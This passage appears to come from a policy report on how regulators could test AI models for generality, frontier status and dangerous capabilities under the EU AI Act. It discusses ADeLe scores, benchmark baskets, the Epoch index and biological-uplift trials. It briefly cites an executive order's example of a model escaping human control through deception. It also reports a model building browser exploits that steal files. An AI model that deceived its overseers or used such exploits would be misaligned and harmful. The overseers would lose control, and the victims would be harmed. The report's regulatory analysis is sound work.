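They then need test questions of known difficulty in each domain. For this they use ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method Zhou and colleagues developed. The framework's four authors all worked on ADeLe too. A written rubric for each ability describes what a question at each level from 0 to 5 demands, and a language model applies the rubrics to every question. A question can demand a lot of one ability and none of another. In the Sally–Anne test from child psychology, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally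 will look for it. An early version of the ADeLe paper suggests that this question might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The ADeLe collection contains 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, labelled on 18 scales. To score a model's logical reasoning at level 3, evaluators take the questions that demand level 3 logic and discard any that demand more than level 3 of something else. Otherwise a model might fail a logic question only because it didn't know the chemistry. They work out the share of correct answers at each level and fit a curve to the results:

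probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (d − a)))

Here d is the demand level, k sets how steeply success falls as questions get harder, and a is the model's ability. When d equals a, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Suppose a model answers 95% of level 2 questions correctly, 80% at level 3, 55% at level 4 and 30% at level 5. The curve crosses 50% at about 4.2, so that is the model's ability score.

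An ability of 4 therefore means that a model fails half the questions at level 4. Psychologists have long used the halfway point because a test separates weaker from stronger performers most sharply there. The halfway point has no particular connection to what the Act means by "competently", and a regulator could equally require 80% success, which would lower every model's score.

### Where the line falls

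Burden and colleagues averaged the domain scores of 15 language models. They tried thresholds mainly between 3 and 4.5 and suggested that 4.0 fits regulators' expectations of competence. The table lists nine of the models, and its last column applies three possible thresholds.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Thresholds passed (3.5, 4.0, 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.56 | None |
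| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 | None |
| R1 distilled, 1.5B | 2.85 | 2.83 | 2.81 | None |
| R1 distilled, 7B | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 | 3.5 |
| R1 distilled, 14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 | 3.5 and 4.0 |
| o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 | 3.5 and 4.0 |
| o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 | All three |

Burden and colleagues write that a threshold of 4.0 captures models that people intuitively regard as general-purpose, giving GPT-4o as the example, but in their own figures GPT-4o scores below 4.0 on all three averages. Llama 3.1 405B also misses the threshold, while the distilled model passes with about a twenty-ninth as many parameters.

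With the threshold at 4.0, Llama would not count as a general-purpose model, so its provider would be exempt from both the duties for general-purpose models and the extra duties for those with systemic risk. That would be absurd, because Llama's training compute is high enough for the Act to presume systemic risk.

Lowering the threshold to 3.75 would admit GPT-4o but still exclude Llama, by 0.02. Of the 15 models, only o1 passes at 4.5, four pass at 4.0, five at 3.75, and the same eight at both 3.5 and 3.0. A regulator would get a more stable result by setting the threshold between 2.85 and 3.63, where none of the 15 models scored, though newer models may since have done so.

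Even a threshold of 3.0 is hard to reconcile with recital 98. Llama 3.2 1B has just over a billion parameters and scores 1.61, so a test that followed the recital would need a threshold of about 1.6. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ran the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, would also fail at 3.0, and Article 3(63) is hard to read as excluding a chatbot that people used for essays, code and recipes. Burden and colleagues aimed to follow the recitals as closely as possible, but they chose the range from 3 to 4 to limit how many models would qualify. Those aims conflict, and Parliament and the Council appear to have preferred the wider category.

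### Averages and pass rules

The type of average determines how far strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Suppose a model scores 4.5 on five of the six scales and 1.5 on the last. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is 4.0. Its geometric mean, the sixth root of the product of the six scores, is 3.75. The harmonic mean, six divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, penalizes the weak domain most and gives 3.38.

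The choice of average hardly matters for the 15 models tested. The three averages usually differ by less than 0.1, and no model changes status at any of the three thresholds in the table. Burden and colleagues conclude that the arithmetic mean is a reasonable choice because it is the simplest. But all 15 are language models with fairly even abilities, and regulators are unlikely to need a test for those. The difficult cases are models with uneven abilities, like the Commission's music generator, and the sample included none of them. Since the legal criterion is generality, the harmonic mean looks like the better choice.

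A regulator could instead set a pass mark in each domain and count the passes. Requiring a pass in every domain is strict, because even the best models have occasional weak spots, and Burden and colleagues suggest three out of four as a possible compromise. The choice of rule can change the result for a model near the threshold. Zhou and colleagues give the distilled 14-billion-parameter model 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for abstraction. If its average over six scales is 4.13, the other three scores average about 3.9, so at least one is below 4.0. With a threshold of 4.0, the model would pass on its average but fail if it had to reach the threshold on every scale.

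Pass rules also depend on what counts as a domain. The framework names four domains, but its trial of pass rules counts subdomains separately, which makes six. Language and reasoning then account for four of the six possible passes.

### Which abilities should count?

Burden and colleagues accept that other domains would be defensible, but their choice has a large effect on the ranking. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depends mostly on its size, while training a model to reason step by step improves its logic, mathematics and abstraction. The framework includes reasoning but none of ADeLe's five knowledge scales, which favours small reasoning models over large models that know more. The supplement by Zhou and colleagues reports that GPT-4o answers 71.3% of all ADeLe questions correctly, the distilled 14-billion-parameter model 69.8% and Llama 3.1 405B 68.3%. On the four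 chosen domains, however, GPT-4o trails the distilled model. The raw percentages aren't a fair measure of generality either, but they show how much the choice of domains can matter.

The framework also omits metacognition, which includes knowing what one doesn't know. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from the labels alone whether a model would answer a question correctly, and a metacognition scale was its most useful input. The framework omits planning too, although many of the tasks companies now give to AI agents depend on it.

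In a later article on the method, the ADeLe Team replies that the initial list of abilities matters little, as long as researchers then check which ones predict performance. The prediction results support the labels. Given a randomly chosen success and a randomly chosen failure, the program predicted a higher chance of success for the actual success about 84% of the time on familiar kinds of task, 81% on new tasks and 75% on benchmarks it had never seen. Guessing would give 50%. (Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports "~88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o. This looks like the same ranking measure, since the paper gives 0.88 for GPT-4o.) *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) has since used the labels to predict, before a model answers, whether it is likely to fail.

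This reply works for prediction, because a program can learn how much weight to give each ability. A legal test has to fix the weights in advance, and different weights would subject different companies to the law. Choosing the weights requires deciding what "general" should mean, which can't be determined from prediction scores.

### A language model as the examiner

GPT-4o assigned the labels, so one company's product could help decide which of its competitors the law covers. Zhou and colleagues compared its labels with those of five people. On an index where 1 means perfect agreement, the people averaged 0.83 among themselves. They then discussed their differences and settled on joint labels, and GPT-4o's agreement with those was 0.86. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.83 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.74, so the method needs a strong model but can use one from more than one supplier.

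Individual labels can still be badly wrong. For one multiple-choice question about the results of fertilisation, the human group rated the demand for applied-science knowledge at 0, while GPT-4o rated it at 4. A few mistakes like this will barely affect an average over thousands of questions, but a systematic bias would distort it.

GPT-4o helped to label the difficulty of the questions and was also one of the 15 models tested. Zhou and colleagues looked for a link between the questions it mislabelled and those it failed, and found an average correlation of −0.06, which is close to zero. Correlations on individual scales, each based on only about 50 questions, ranged from −0.35 to 0.38. The lowest was for attention and search, one of the framework's four domains. That is weak evidence of a problem, but a provider challenging its classification in court would bring it up.

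A regulator could reduce these risks by publishing the labels and freezing them, so that every provider faced the same test. It would still need a labeller for new questions, which it would have to add regularly because contamination makes old questions too easy.

### Tying the levels to people

A rubric level is only a description, so level 4 in one domain may be much harder than level 4 in another. Burden and colleagues propose anchoring the levels to human performance. On the new scale, one person in ten could solve a level 1 question, one in a hundred a level 2 question, and one in 10^l a question at level l. The published scores haven't been anchored this way. The change could be large for the Sally–Anne example, because most children pass that test by about age five, whereas only one person in 10,000 could solve a level 4 question on the human scale.

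The difficulty is finding enough people. A few dozen volunteers per question are enough for the lowest levels, but confirming a level 5 question directly would take around 100,000. Burden and colleagues suggest three ways round this:

- Measure the middle levels and extend the curve to the harder ones.
- Use language models to pick out the hardest questions, and show only a few of those to human experts.
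- Recruit people who are likely to succeed, which at least confirms that somebody can solve the question.

Extending the curve assumes that success keeps falling at the same rate beyond the last measured level, which nobody can check without the missing volunteers. Testing experts shows that a question is solvable but gives little information about how rare the ability is. These flaws matter because a threshold of 4.0 would lie in the region that researchers have to estimate. It would also require a model to solve half of the problems that only one person in 10,000 can solve, which is far more than "competently" ordinarily means. A threshold of 1 or 2 would be closer to the ordinary meaning and much easier to check.

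The regulator would also have to decide which people to compare models with. Graduates find most of these questions easier than the general public does, so a scale based on graduates would put the same questions at lower levels and give every model a lower score. Burden and colleagues recommend screening volunteers by education and giving different groups some of the same questions to link their results. This makes the comparison consistent but doesn't determine which group to use.

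### The models of 2026

The latest models with published ADeLe profiles are o1 and the R1 distillations, from late 2024 and early 2025. Microsoft's summary mentions gains for GPT-5 but gives no scores. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much stronger models have come out since the first version and is asking other researchers to help extend ADeLe.

The average of 5.33 for o1 is already above the highest level that the rubrics describe, so it comes partly from extending the fitted curve. Zhou and colleagues say that the collection has very few good questions at level 5 or above. In their plot of the results, only 19 of the questions used to score attention and search are at level 5, and only one of those used to score verbal expression is. The leading language models of 2026 are considerably stronger than o1 and would almost certainly pass any of the thresholds discussed here, but ADeLe in its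 present form couldn't measure by how much.

Those models are clearly general-purpose, but small and specialised models can be harder to classify, and the method could already help with some of them. A provider whose language model was trained with just under 10^23 FLOP has no agreed way to show whether the Commission's exception applies to the model. A set of ability scores would be better evidence than an argument about the meaning of "significant". A reduced version of ADeLe with 6,179 questions gives similar profiles, so testing needn't be prohibitively expensive. A low score would free the provider from the duties, which would give it an incentive to let its model fail, so the regulator would have to run or supervise the test.

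The method is not ready for image, video and music generators. Burden and colleagues say that evaluators should test each model in the medium it works in, but ADeLe's questions are all text, and no one has yet written an equivalent for models that can output only images, video or music.

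## How can a regulator test whether a model is among the most advanced?

When a provider contests the AI Act's compute presumption, or the Commission considers designating a model below the compute threshold, someone has to decide whether the model has high-impact capabilities. This requires comparing it with the most advanced current models, using an agreed way of ranking models by ability.

### Fixed and relative definitions

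A law can define the most advanced models in two ways. A fixed definition sets a level of ability and covers every model that reaches it, no matter when the model appears. A relative definition compares each model with its contemporaries, so the level a model must reach rises as they improve.

The performance clause in the May 2024 draft of SB 1047 was a fixed definition, because it compared every later model with one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. No model could drop out of the category, and more would enter it each year. *Legal Considerations* reproduces the bill's wording, which based the comparison on whichever benchmarks people commonly used to rate leading models.

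The clause was hard to apply because no known model of 2024 had used that much compute. A developer would have had to extrapolate from smaller models to estimate what such a model would have scored, and then predict whether its own would do as well. Naming a real model or listing benchmark scores would have made this much easier. The legislature dropped the clause in favour of the cost floor.

Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities in relative terms, as capabilities at least equal to those of "the most advanced" general-purpose models. The Center for Data Innovation presents it as an example for American law because it contains no fixed figure. Read literally, the article might cover only the models tied for most advanced, since every other model falls short of them. Almost any provider could then rebut the compute presumption. The plural "models" suggests a larger group,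 but the article doesn't specify how large, or whether a model has to match the group in every ability or only overall.

Two other definitions use time to decide which models count. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by AI companies, gives its membership criteria in *Our mission*, which defines a frontier model as one that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The Forum deliberately made this wider than the current state of the art so that more companies could take part. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of the leading developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include any general-purpose model or system "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of benchmarks. They regard the inclusion of systems as the main difference from the Forum's definition.

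The two rules also give different results if progress stops. Suppose a new model exactly equals the best existing one, which is 18 months old. The new model qualifies under the auditing definition because it isn't behind, but it doesn't meet the Forum's because it doesn't outperform the old one. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in any rule based on time. When scores rise slowly, a year's progress covers a narrow range of scores and very few systems fall within it, while a sudden advance widens the range and brings in many.

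Any relative definition makes a company's legal position depend on what its competitors release. A developer planning a model for next year can calculate its training compute, but can't know how good other models will be by then. This helps explain why legislators have mostly preferred definitions based on compute and revenue.

### Choosing the benchmarks

None of these definitions specifies which benchmarks to use or how to combine the results. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) specify both for Article 3(64) in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. Like Burden and colleagues, they wrote for the Joint Research Centre and give only their own views.

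They want benchmarks that are widely accepted, general, public, affordable and not yet saturated, and they offer rules of thumb. More than 100 citations would show acceptance. A benchmark is too expensive if it costs over $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. It is saturated once the three best models are all within one percentage point of the maximum. Their suggested basket contains six:

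- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, with ten options each
- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour
- MATH level 5, the hardest level of a collection of mathematics problems
- HumanEval, short programming exercises
- a subset of SWE-bench Verified, in which a model works as an agent to fix faults in real software
- a subset of MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine learning engineering

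Their trial used only the first four, on 33 models. It therefore didn't test work as an agent, although they say the basket should include at least one such test.

### From four results to one score

Hobbhahn and colleagues combine the results using principal component analysis, a statistical method for summarising measurements that tend to rise and fall together. The method treats each model as a point on a chart with four axes, one for each benchmark. Such a chart can't be drawn, but the arithmetic is the same as for two axes. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so the points form a long, narrow cloud. The method finds the line that runs along the length of the cloud, called the first principal component, and a model's position on that line is its score. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this score as general capability.

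They first rescale the results, so that a benchmark doesn't count for more merely because its scores are more spread out. Each benchmark then contributes the following amount to a model's score:

p × (x − m) / s

Here x is the model's result as a fraction between 0 and 1, m is the average result of the 33 models, s measures how widely their results spread, and p is the benchmark's weight in the first component. A model with average results on everything scores zero. With the trial's values for p, m and s, the four contributions add up to:

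Score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH level 5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' results on it were the least spread out, so each point of difference counts for more.

The formula ranks models but doesn't determine where the most advanced group begins. For that, the regulator chooses a reference model that it considers to be on the borderline, and the reference model's score becomes the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o as an illustration. Its results give:

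3.27 × 0.439 + 2.60 × 0.735 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 = 0.98

With unrounded weights the sum is 0.99, which is the threshold. The same calculation gives OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model released in January 2025, a score of 3.08, or 3.11 with unrounded weights, the highest of the 33.

The first component accounts for 69% of the variation in the models' results, so the score discards the remaining 31%. The four benchmarks have almost equal influence on the score, between 23% and 26% each. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect that a plain average would give much the same ranking, and they offer a simplified version based on one. In their data, it gives the same classification. Nine models score at least as high as GPT-4o on the formula, and the same nine match or beat its average of 63.8%. The average is preferable because a court or a small company could check it in a minute.

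### Screening in three stages

Most models are obviously not among the most advanced, and testing them on everything would waste money. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore propose three stages, with illustrative pass marks. The first stage excludes models that score below 65% on MMLU-Pro. The second excludes those that score below 40% on GPQA-diamond or below 45% on MATH level 5. In the third, the remaining models are tested on the other benchmarks and given an overall score. Of the 33 models, 14 would pass the first stage, 11 the second and nine the third.

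| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 | Passes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 | Passes |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 | Sets the threshold |
| Mistral Large (November 2024) | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 | Fails at stage three |
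| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 | Fails at stage two |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 | Fails at stage one |

Llama 3.1 405B just reaches the pass mark in mathematics, so it fails the second stage only because of its GPQA-diamond score. The proposal's wording leaves some doubt about whether failing one of the two tests is enough to fail the stage, but Llama's overall score of 0.52 would exclude it at the third stage anyway.

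This reverses what the compute threshold implies for two of the models. Llama is above the Act's threshold but fails the test, while DeepSeek-V3 is below it but passes. If the Commission adopted such a test, Llama's provider could use the result to rebut the presumption, and the Commission could use V3's result to designate that model. Hobbhahn and colleagues, however, leave open whether their method is suitable for deciding which models pose systemic risk.

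### How stable is the ranking?

Hobbhahn and colleagues checked whether the ranking stays similar when the data changes. They compared the old and new rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of all pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise, standard deviation 2.5 percentage points | 0.97 |
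| Random noise, 5 points | 0.91 |
| Random noise, 10 points | 0.82 |
| Any one benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Any two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed (average of 100 trials) | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed (average of 100 trials) | 0.81 |

The paper gives two values for the largest noise, 0.7208 and 0.8182. The 33 models form 528 pairs, and only 0.8182 corresponds to a whole number of swaps (48), so 0.7208 is probably left over from a draft.

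These correlations are high, and Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes. But a regulator mainly needs to know how many models cross the threshold. A swap between two weak models has no legal effect, while a small change near 0.99 could have a large one. Mistral Large is 0.05 below GPT-4o, and about three more correct answers on the 198 questions of GPQA-diamond would close that gap. If the regulator removed HumanEval and kept the other weights, Mistral Large would overtake GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected that HumanEval was already saturated by May 2025, so it would be an early candidate for removal. Mistral could then have acquired new duties without changing its model.

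### A strong model near the bottom

DeepSeek-R1 came 31st of the 33, which is clearly wrong because DeepSeek made R1 by training the base version of V3 to reason step by step, and V3 came fifth. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that R1 constantly ran out of tokens before submitting an answer. The test limited how much text it could produce, and it reached the limit while still reasoning. R1 scored 7.1% on GPQA-diamond, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so a routine check for scores below chance would have caught the error.

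Other results look doubtful too. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, scored 1.5% on GPQA-diamond and 80.5% on HumanEval, which suggests the same problem. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73.3% on MATH level 5, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled a few gaps in the data with statistical estimates, and the Llama figure may be one of them. They describe the trial as a proof of concept with many known failures and say a real implementation would have to be much more rigorous.

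The R1 error matters for the law because it would have exempted a strong model at the first stage without anyone cheating. For these four benchmarks, the proposed procedure fixes the prompt style, randomness setting and number of runs, but not the token limit. A regulator's result would override the provider's if it were substantially better and used the same methods, but a regulator using the same token limit would have repeated the error. The procedure needs to set a token limit high enough for reasoning models and raise it as they reason at greater length.

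### The ceiling at 4.90

The highest possible score is 3.27 + 2.60 + 2.30 + 1.98 − 5.25 = 4.90, which a model gets by answering every question correctly. Three models that all reached at least 99% on every benchmark would score at least 4.80, so their scores could differ by at most 0.10. The leading models of late 2026 are probably close to that maximum, or to a slightly lower one set by errors in the answer keys, since they score close to 100% on much harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

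Saturation does little harm to a fixed definition, because a regulator could keep GPT-4o's score of 0.99 as the threshold for decades and still tell which models pass. Under a relative definition, the threshold has to rise with the leading models, and the formula can't separate models that score near 4.90. Hobbhahn and colleagues would replace saturated benchmarks at regular reviews. But a new basket brings new weights and a new scale, so the regulator would have to retest older models to compare scores from before and after a review, as the 12-month rules require.

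### An index with no maximum

Researchers at Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare models across longer periods. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so models released several years apart have few useful tests in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how to combine results from different tests. Suppose model A took only an old test, model C took only a new one, and model B took both. B's two results show how much harder the new test is, so A can be compared with C.

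The index does this for many models and benchmarks at once, by fitting a curve for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s determines how steeply scores rise with capability. The curve has the same shape as the one in ADeLe, but Epoch infers difficulty from the results instead of taking it from written rubrics. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum, because a harder benchmark can always extend it.

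Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored a record 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch has also begun to calculate the probability that one model is more capable than another. It gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance for Claude Fable 5.1. A regulator could use these probabilities to set a standard of proof, for instance by covering a model only if it is at least 90% likely to match the reference model.

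An index like this makes the 12-month rules testable. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro led the index in November 2025 with a score of 154, according to Epoch AI. A year later, the threshold would have been about 154, 20 points below the record, and GPT-5, at 150, would have fallen below it. But "a year behind" can also mean a year's progress at the usual pace. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which would put the threshold at 160. A model that scored 157 would be covered on the first reading and exempt on the second. The 154 threshold is also uncertain, because Epoch's 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4.

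### What a single index leaves out

A model's index score can change even when the model doesn't. Epoch fits all its data together, so new results for some models can shift the scores of others. Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, three points below its score in November. These shifts hardly matter on a chart of long-term progress, but a company near a legal threshold would want the regulator to freeze the scores for a stated period. Epoch also requires results on at least four benchmarks, which an unreleased model may not have.

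Which company leads depends on the subject. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics, a record, but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. A specialised model may get a low overall score even if it excels in its own field. These differences matter for Article 3(64) because "capabilities" could mean overall ability or each ability separately, and the second reading would cover more models.

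Different indexes can rank the same models differently. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also puts Claude Fable 5.2 first, but it gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 59 and GPT-6 Astra about 57, the reverse of Epoch's more likely order. This disagreement could decide which of the two models was covered under a literal reading of Article 3(64), but it would have no effect under a 12-month rule because both are well inside the category.

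Index scores are also an imperfect guide to how well models do useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks drawn from Epoch's own research and publishing. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index. Failing a human standard doesn't affect the models' status under Article 3(64), which only compares models with one another. The 17-point gap is more troubling, because it suggests that models with similar index scores can differ considerably in what they can do.

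### Models that leave the category

One objection to relative definitions is that a model can leave the category while remaining just as dangerous. Under both 12-month rules, a model leaves the category a year after a better one appears. By Epoch's scores, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra in November 2026, so GPT-6 Astra would leave in November 2027 even though its abilities would be unchanged.

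The Joint Research Centre proposal has the same effect. Hobbhahn and colleagues write that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference model than GPT-4o. Their trial included neither, but it did include o1-preview, which scored 2.79. If that score were the threshold, only o1-preview and o3-mini would still pass, out of the nine models that passed in the trial. The seven that would no longer pass include DeepSeek-V3, whose weights anyone can still download.

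A 12-month rule could soon exclude models that can hack web browsers. Bogaart and colleagues report that in an offline test by Epoch researchers, GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The attacks could steal files from anyone who visited a web page that the model had prepared. In October 2026, the best model with downloadable weights was about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A 12-month rule based on cybersecurity scores would therefore stop covering that model in the spring of 2027. New models are an even bigger problem, because one released in 2028 with GLM 5.3's hacking ability would probably never enter the category, and its developer would have no duty to test it.

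Defenders of relative definitions can reply that the most advanced models need special treatment because nobody yet understands what they can do, and that once regulators understand a model, they can address its risks with more precise rules. *Legal Considerations* describes "epistemic" definitions of this kind, under which a model leaves the frontier category when regulators are familiar enough with its capabilities and risks. The American rules on new chemicals follow the same logic.

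This is a good reason to let models leave the category, but only if the more precise rules exist. It doesn't justify removing them after a fixed period. People learn a lot about a model from a year of public use, but an agency that never examined GPT-6 Astra may know little more about its biological or cyber risks in November 2027 than it did at release. The paper concedes that a regulator would need either a proxy for its familiarity with a model or a formal process for deciding when it had learned enough.

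The objection is much weaker if a law uses both kinds of definition. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit rule could have several thresholds and cover any system that meets at least one. One threshold would be relative and measure general capability, and the others would concern specific risks. Their main reason is that a narrow system, such as one trained on particular kinds of scientific data, may be dangerous despite poor general scores. Such a rule would also cover GLM 5.3 for as long as it could break into a browser, even after newer models scored far higher on every general index.

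## Can dangerous capabilities and superintelligence be defined by tests?

Drafters who base a definition on a dangerous ability have to decide how much of the ability is dangerous, and evaluators need evidence that a particular model has it.

Executive Order 14110 contained such a definition, although its compute threshold decided who had to report. A model was a "dual-use foundation model" if it performed very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. The order gave three examples:

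- making it substantially easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically;
- escaping human control through deception or concealment.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block users from its dangerous abilities. This is sensible because safeguards can fail and people can remove them. But it meant evaluators had to judge what the model could do without its safeguards and after any easy modification, and the order didn't define "easily" or "substantially".

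*Legal Considerations* says this definition is weak because it relies on subjective evaluation. A capability definition can instead give specific, objective criteria, which the paper describes as better suited to regulations than to statutes.

### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company says it will strengthen its safeguards. The table summarises their thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

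| Threshold | Who would receive the help | What the help would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower | People with basic technical training | Making and using known types of weapon |
| Anthropic, higher | Threat actors such as teams with expert support | Making novel weapons |
| OpenAI, "High" | Novices with some relevant background | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Experts, or no one if the model can do all the work | Creating a highly dangerous new threat, or producing a regulated one without human help |
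| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Causing additional harm on a severe scale in set scenarios |

These thresholds are easier to test than the executive order's definition because most of them specify who receives the help and what kind of weapon it is for. An evaluator can recruit people with basic training and see how far they get. The amount of help is still vague. Anthropic requires "significant" help and OpenAI requires "meaningful" help, but neither gives a number.

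The result also depends on what the model is compared with. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. The same model would probably show a smaller benefit in a trial whose control group could use today's search engines, which answer many questions with AI.

A company also decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold and what happens next. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause development. A legislature could borrow the companies' thresholds, but it would have to write the consequences into law and decide who judges whether a model has crossed them.

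### Has a model crossed the lower biological threshold?

Anthropic's lower threshold, for help with known weapons, has the most public evidence. Written questions are the least expensive way to gather such evidence. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities, even with internet access, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. This shows that a model can have knowledge a novice lacks, but not whether the novice could use it.

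Planning trials come closer to the threshold. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had people draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model and some with only the internet. Those who used the model scored about 2.5 times as high, well short of the fivefold improvement that Anthropic had treated as a sign of significant extra risk. But the company decided it could no longer rule out the dangerous capability and released the model with the stronger safeguards.

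The most realistic evidence comes from a laboratory experiment in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), in which Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models. Together, their tasks resembled the production of a virus from genetic material. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

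This result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. So few people finished in either group that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate due to AI. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI moderately hindering people or helping them a lot. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are much more capable.

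The three kinds of evidence support different conclusions, so the legal result would depend on which side has the burden of proof. A regulator that had to prove that mid-2025 models significantly help novices would probably have lost, with this trial as the main evidence for the defence. Developers that had to prove the opposite would probably have lost too, because the trial doesn't rule out a large effect. Anthropic in effect accepted the burden of proof when it strengthened its safeguards without proof that Opus 4 was dangerous.

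### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the higher threshold

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

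Nobody can run the direct test, which would mean asking a team of experts to design a pathogen worse than any known one and then checking whether it worked. Evaluators have to use harmless substitutes and ask specialists what the results imply about the real task. Qualified panels could disagree about the same results, so the higher threshold is not yet a testable definition, although it concerns the greater danger.

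A regulator could improve on this by specifying the substitute tasks and the pass mark in advance. For example, it might count a model as over the threshold if expert teams using it solved a certain share of unpublished design problems. Everyone applying the test would then get the same answer, but its accuracy would depend on how well solving those problems predicts the ability to build a real weapon, which no one can safely check.

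### Scoring general intelligence

Other proposals define advanced AI by comparing its overall ability with people's. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for such systems, including "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as a person across most mental tasks. According to the review, courts in many countries give a legal term its ordinary meaning, which may differ from the expert meaning. A statute that used "AGI" or "superintelligence" without defining it would therefore leave a judge to choose among competing meanings.

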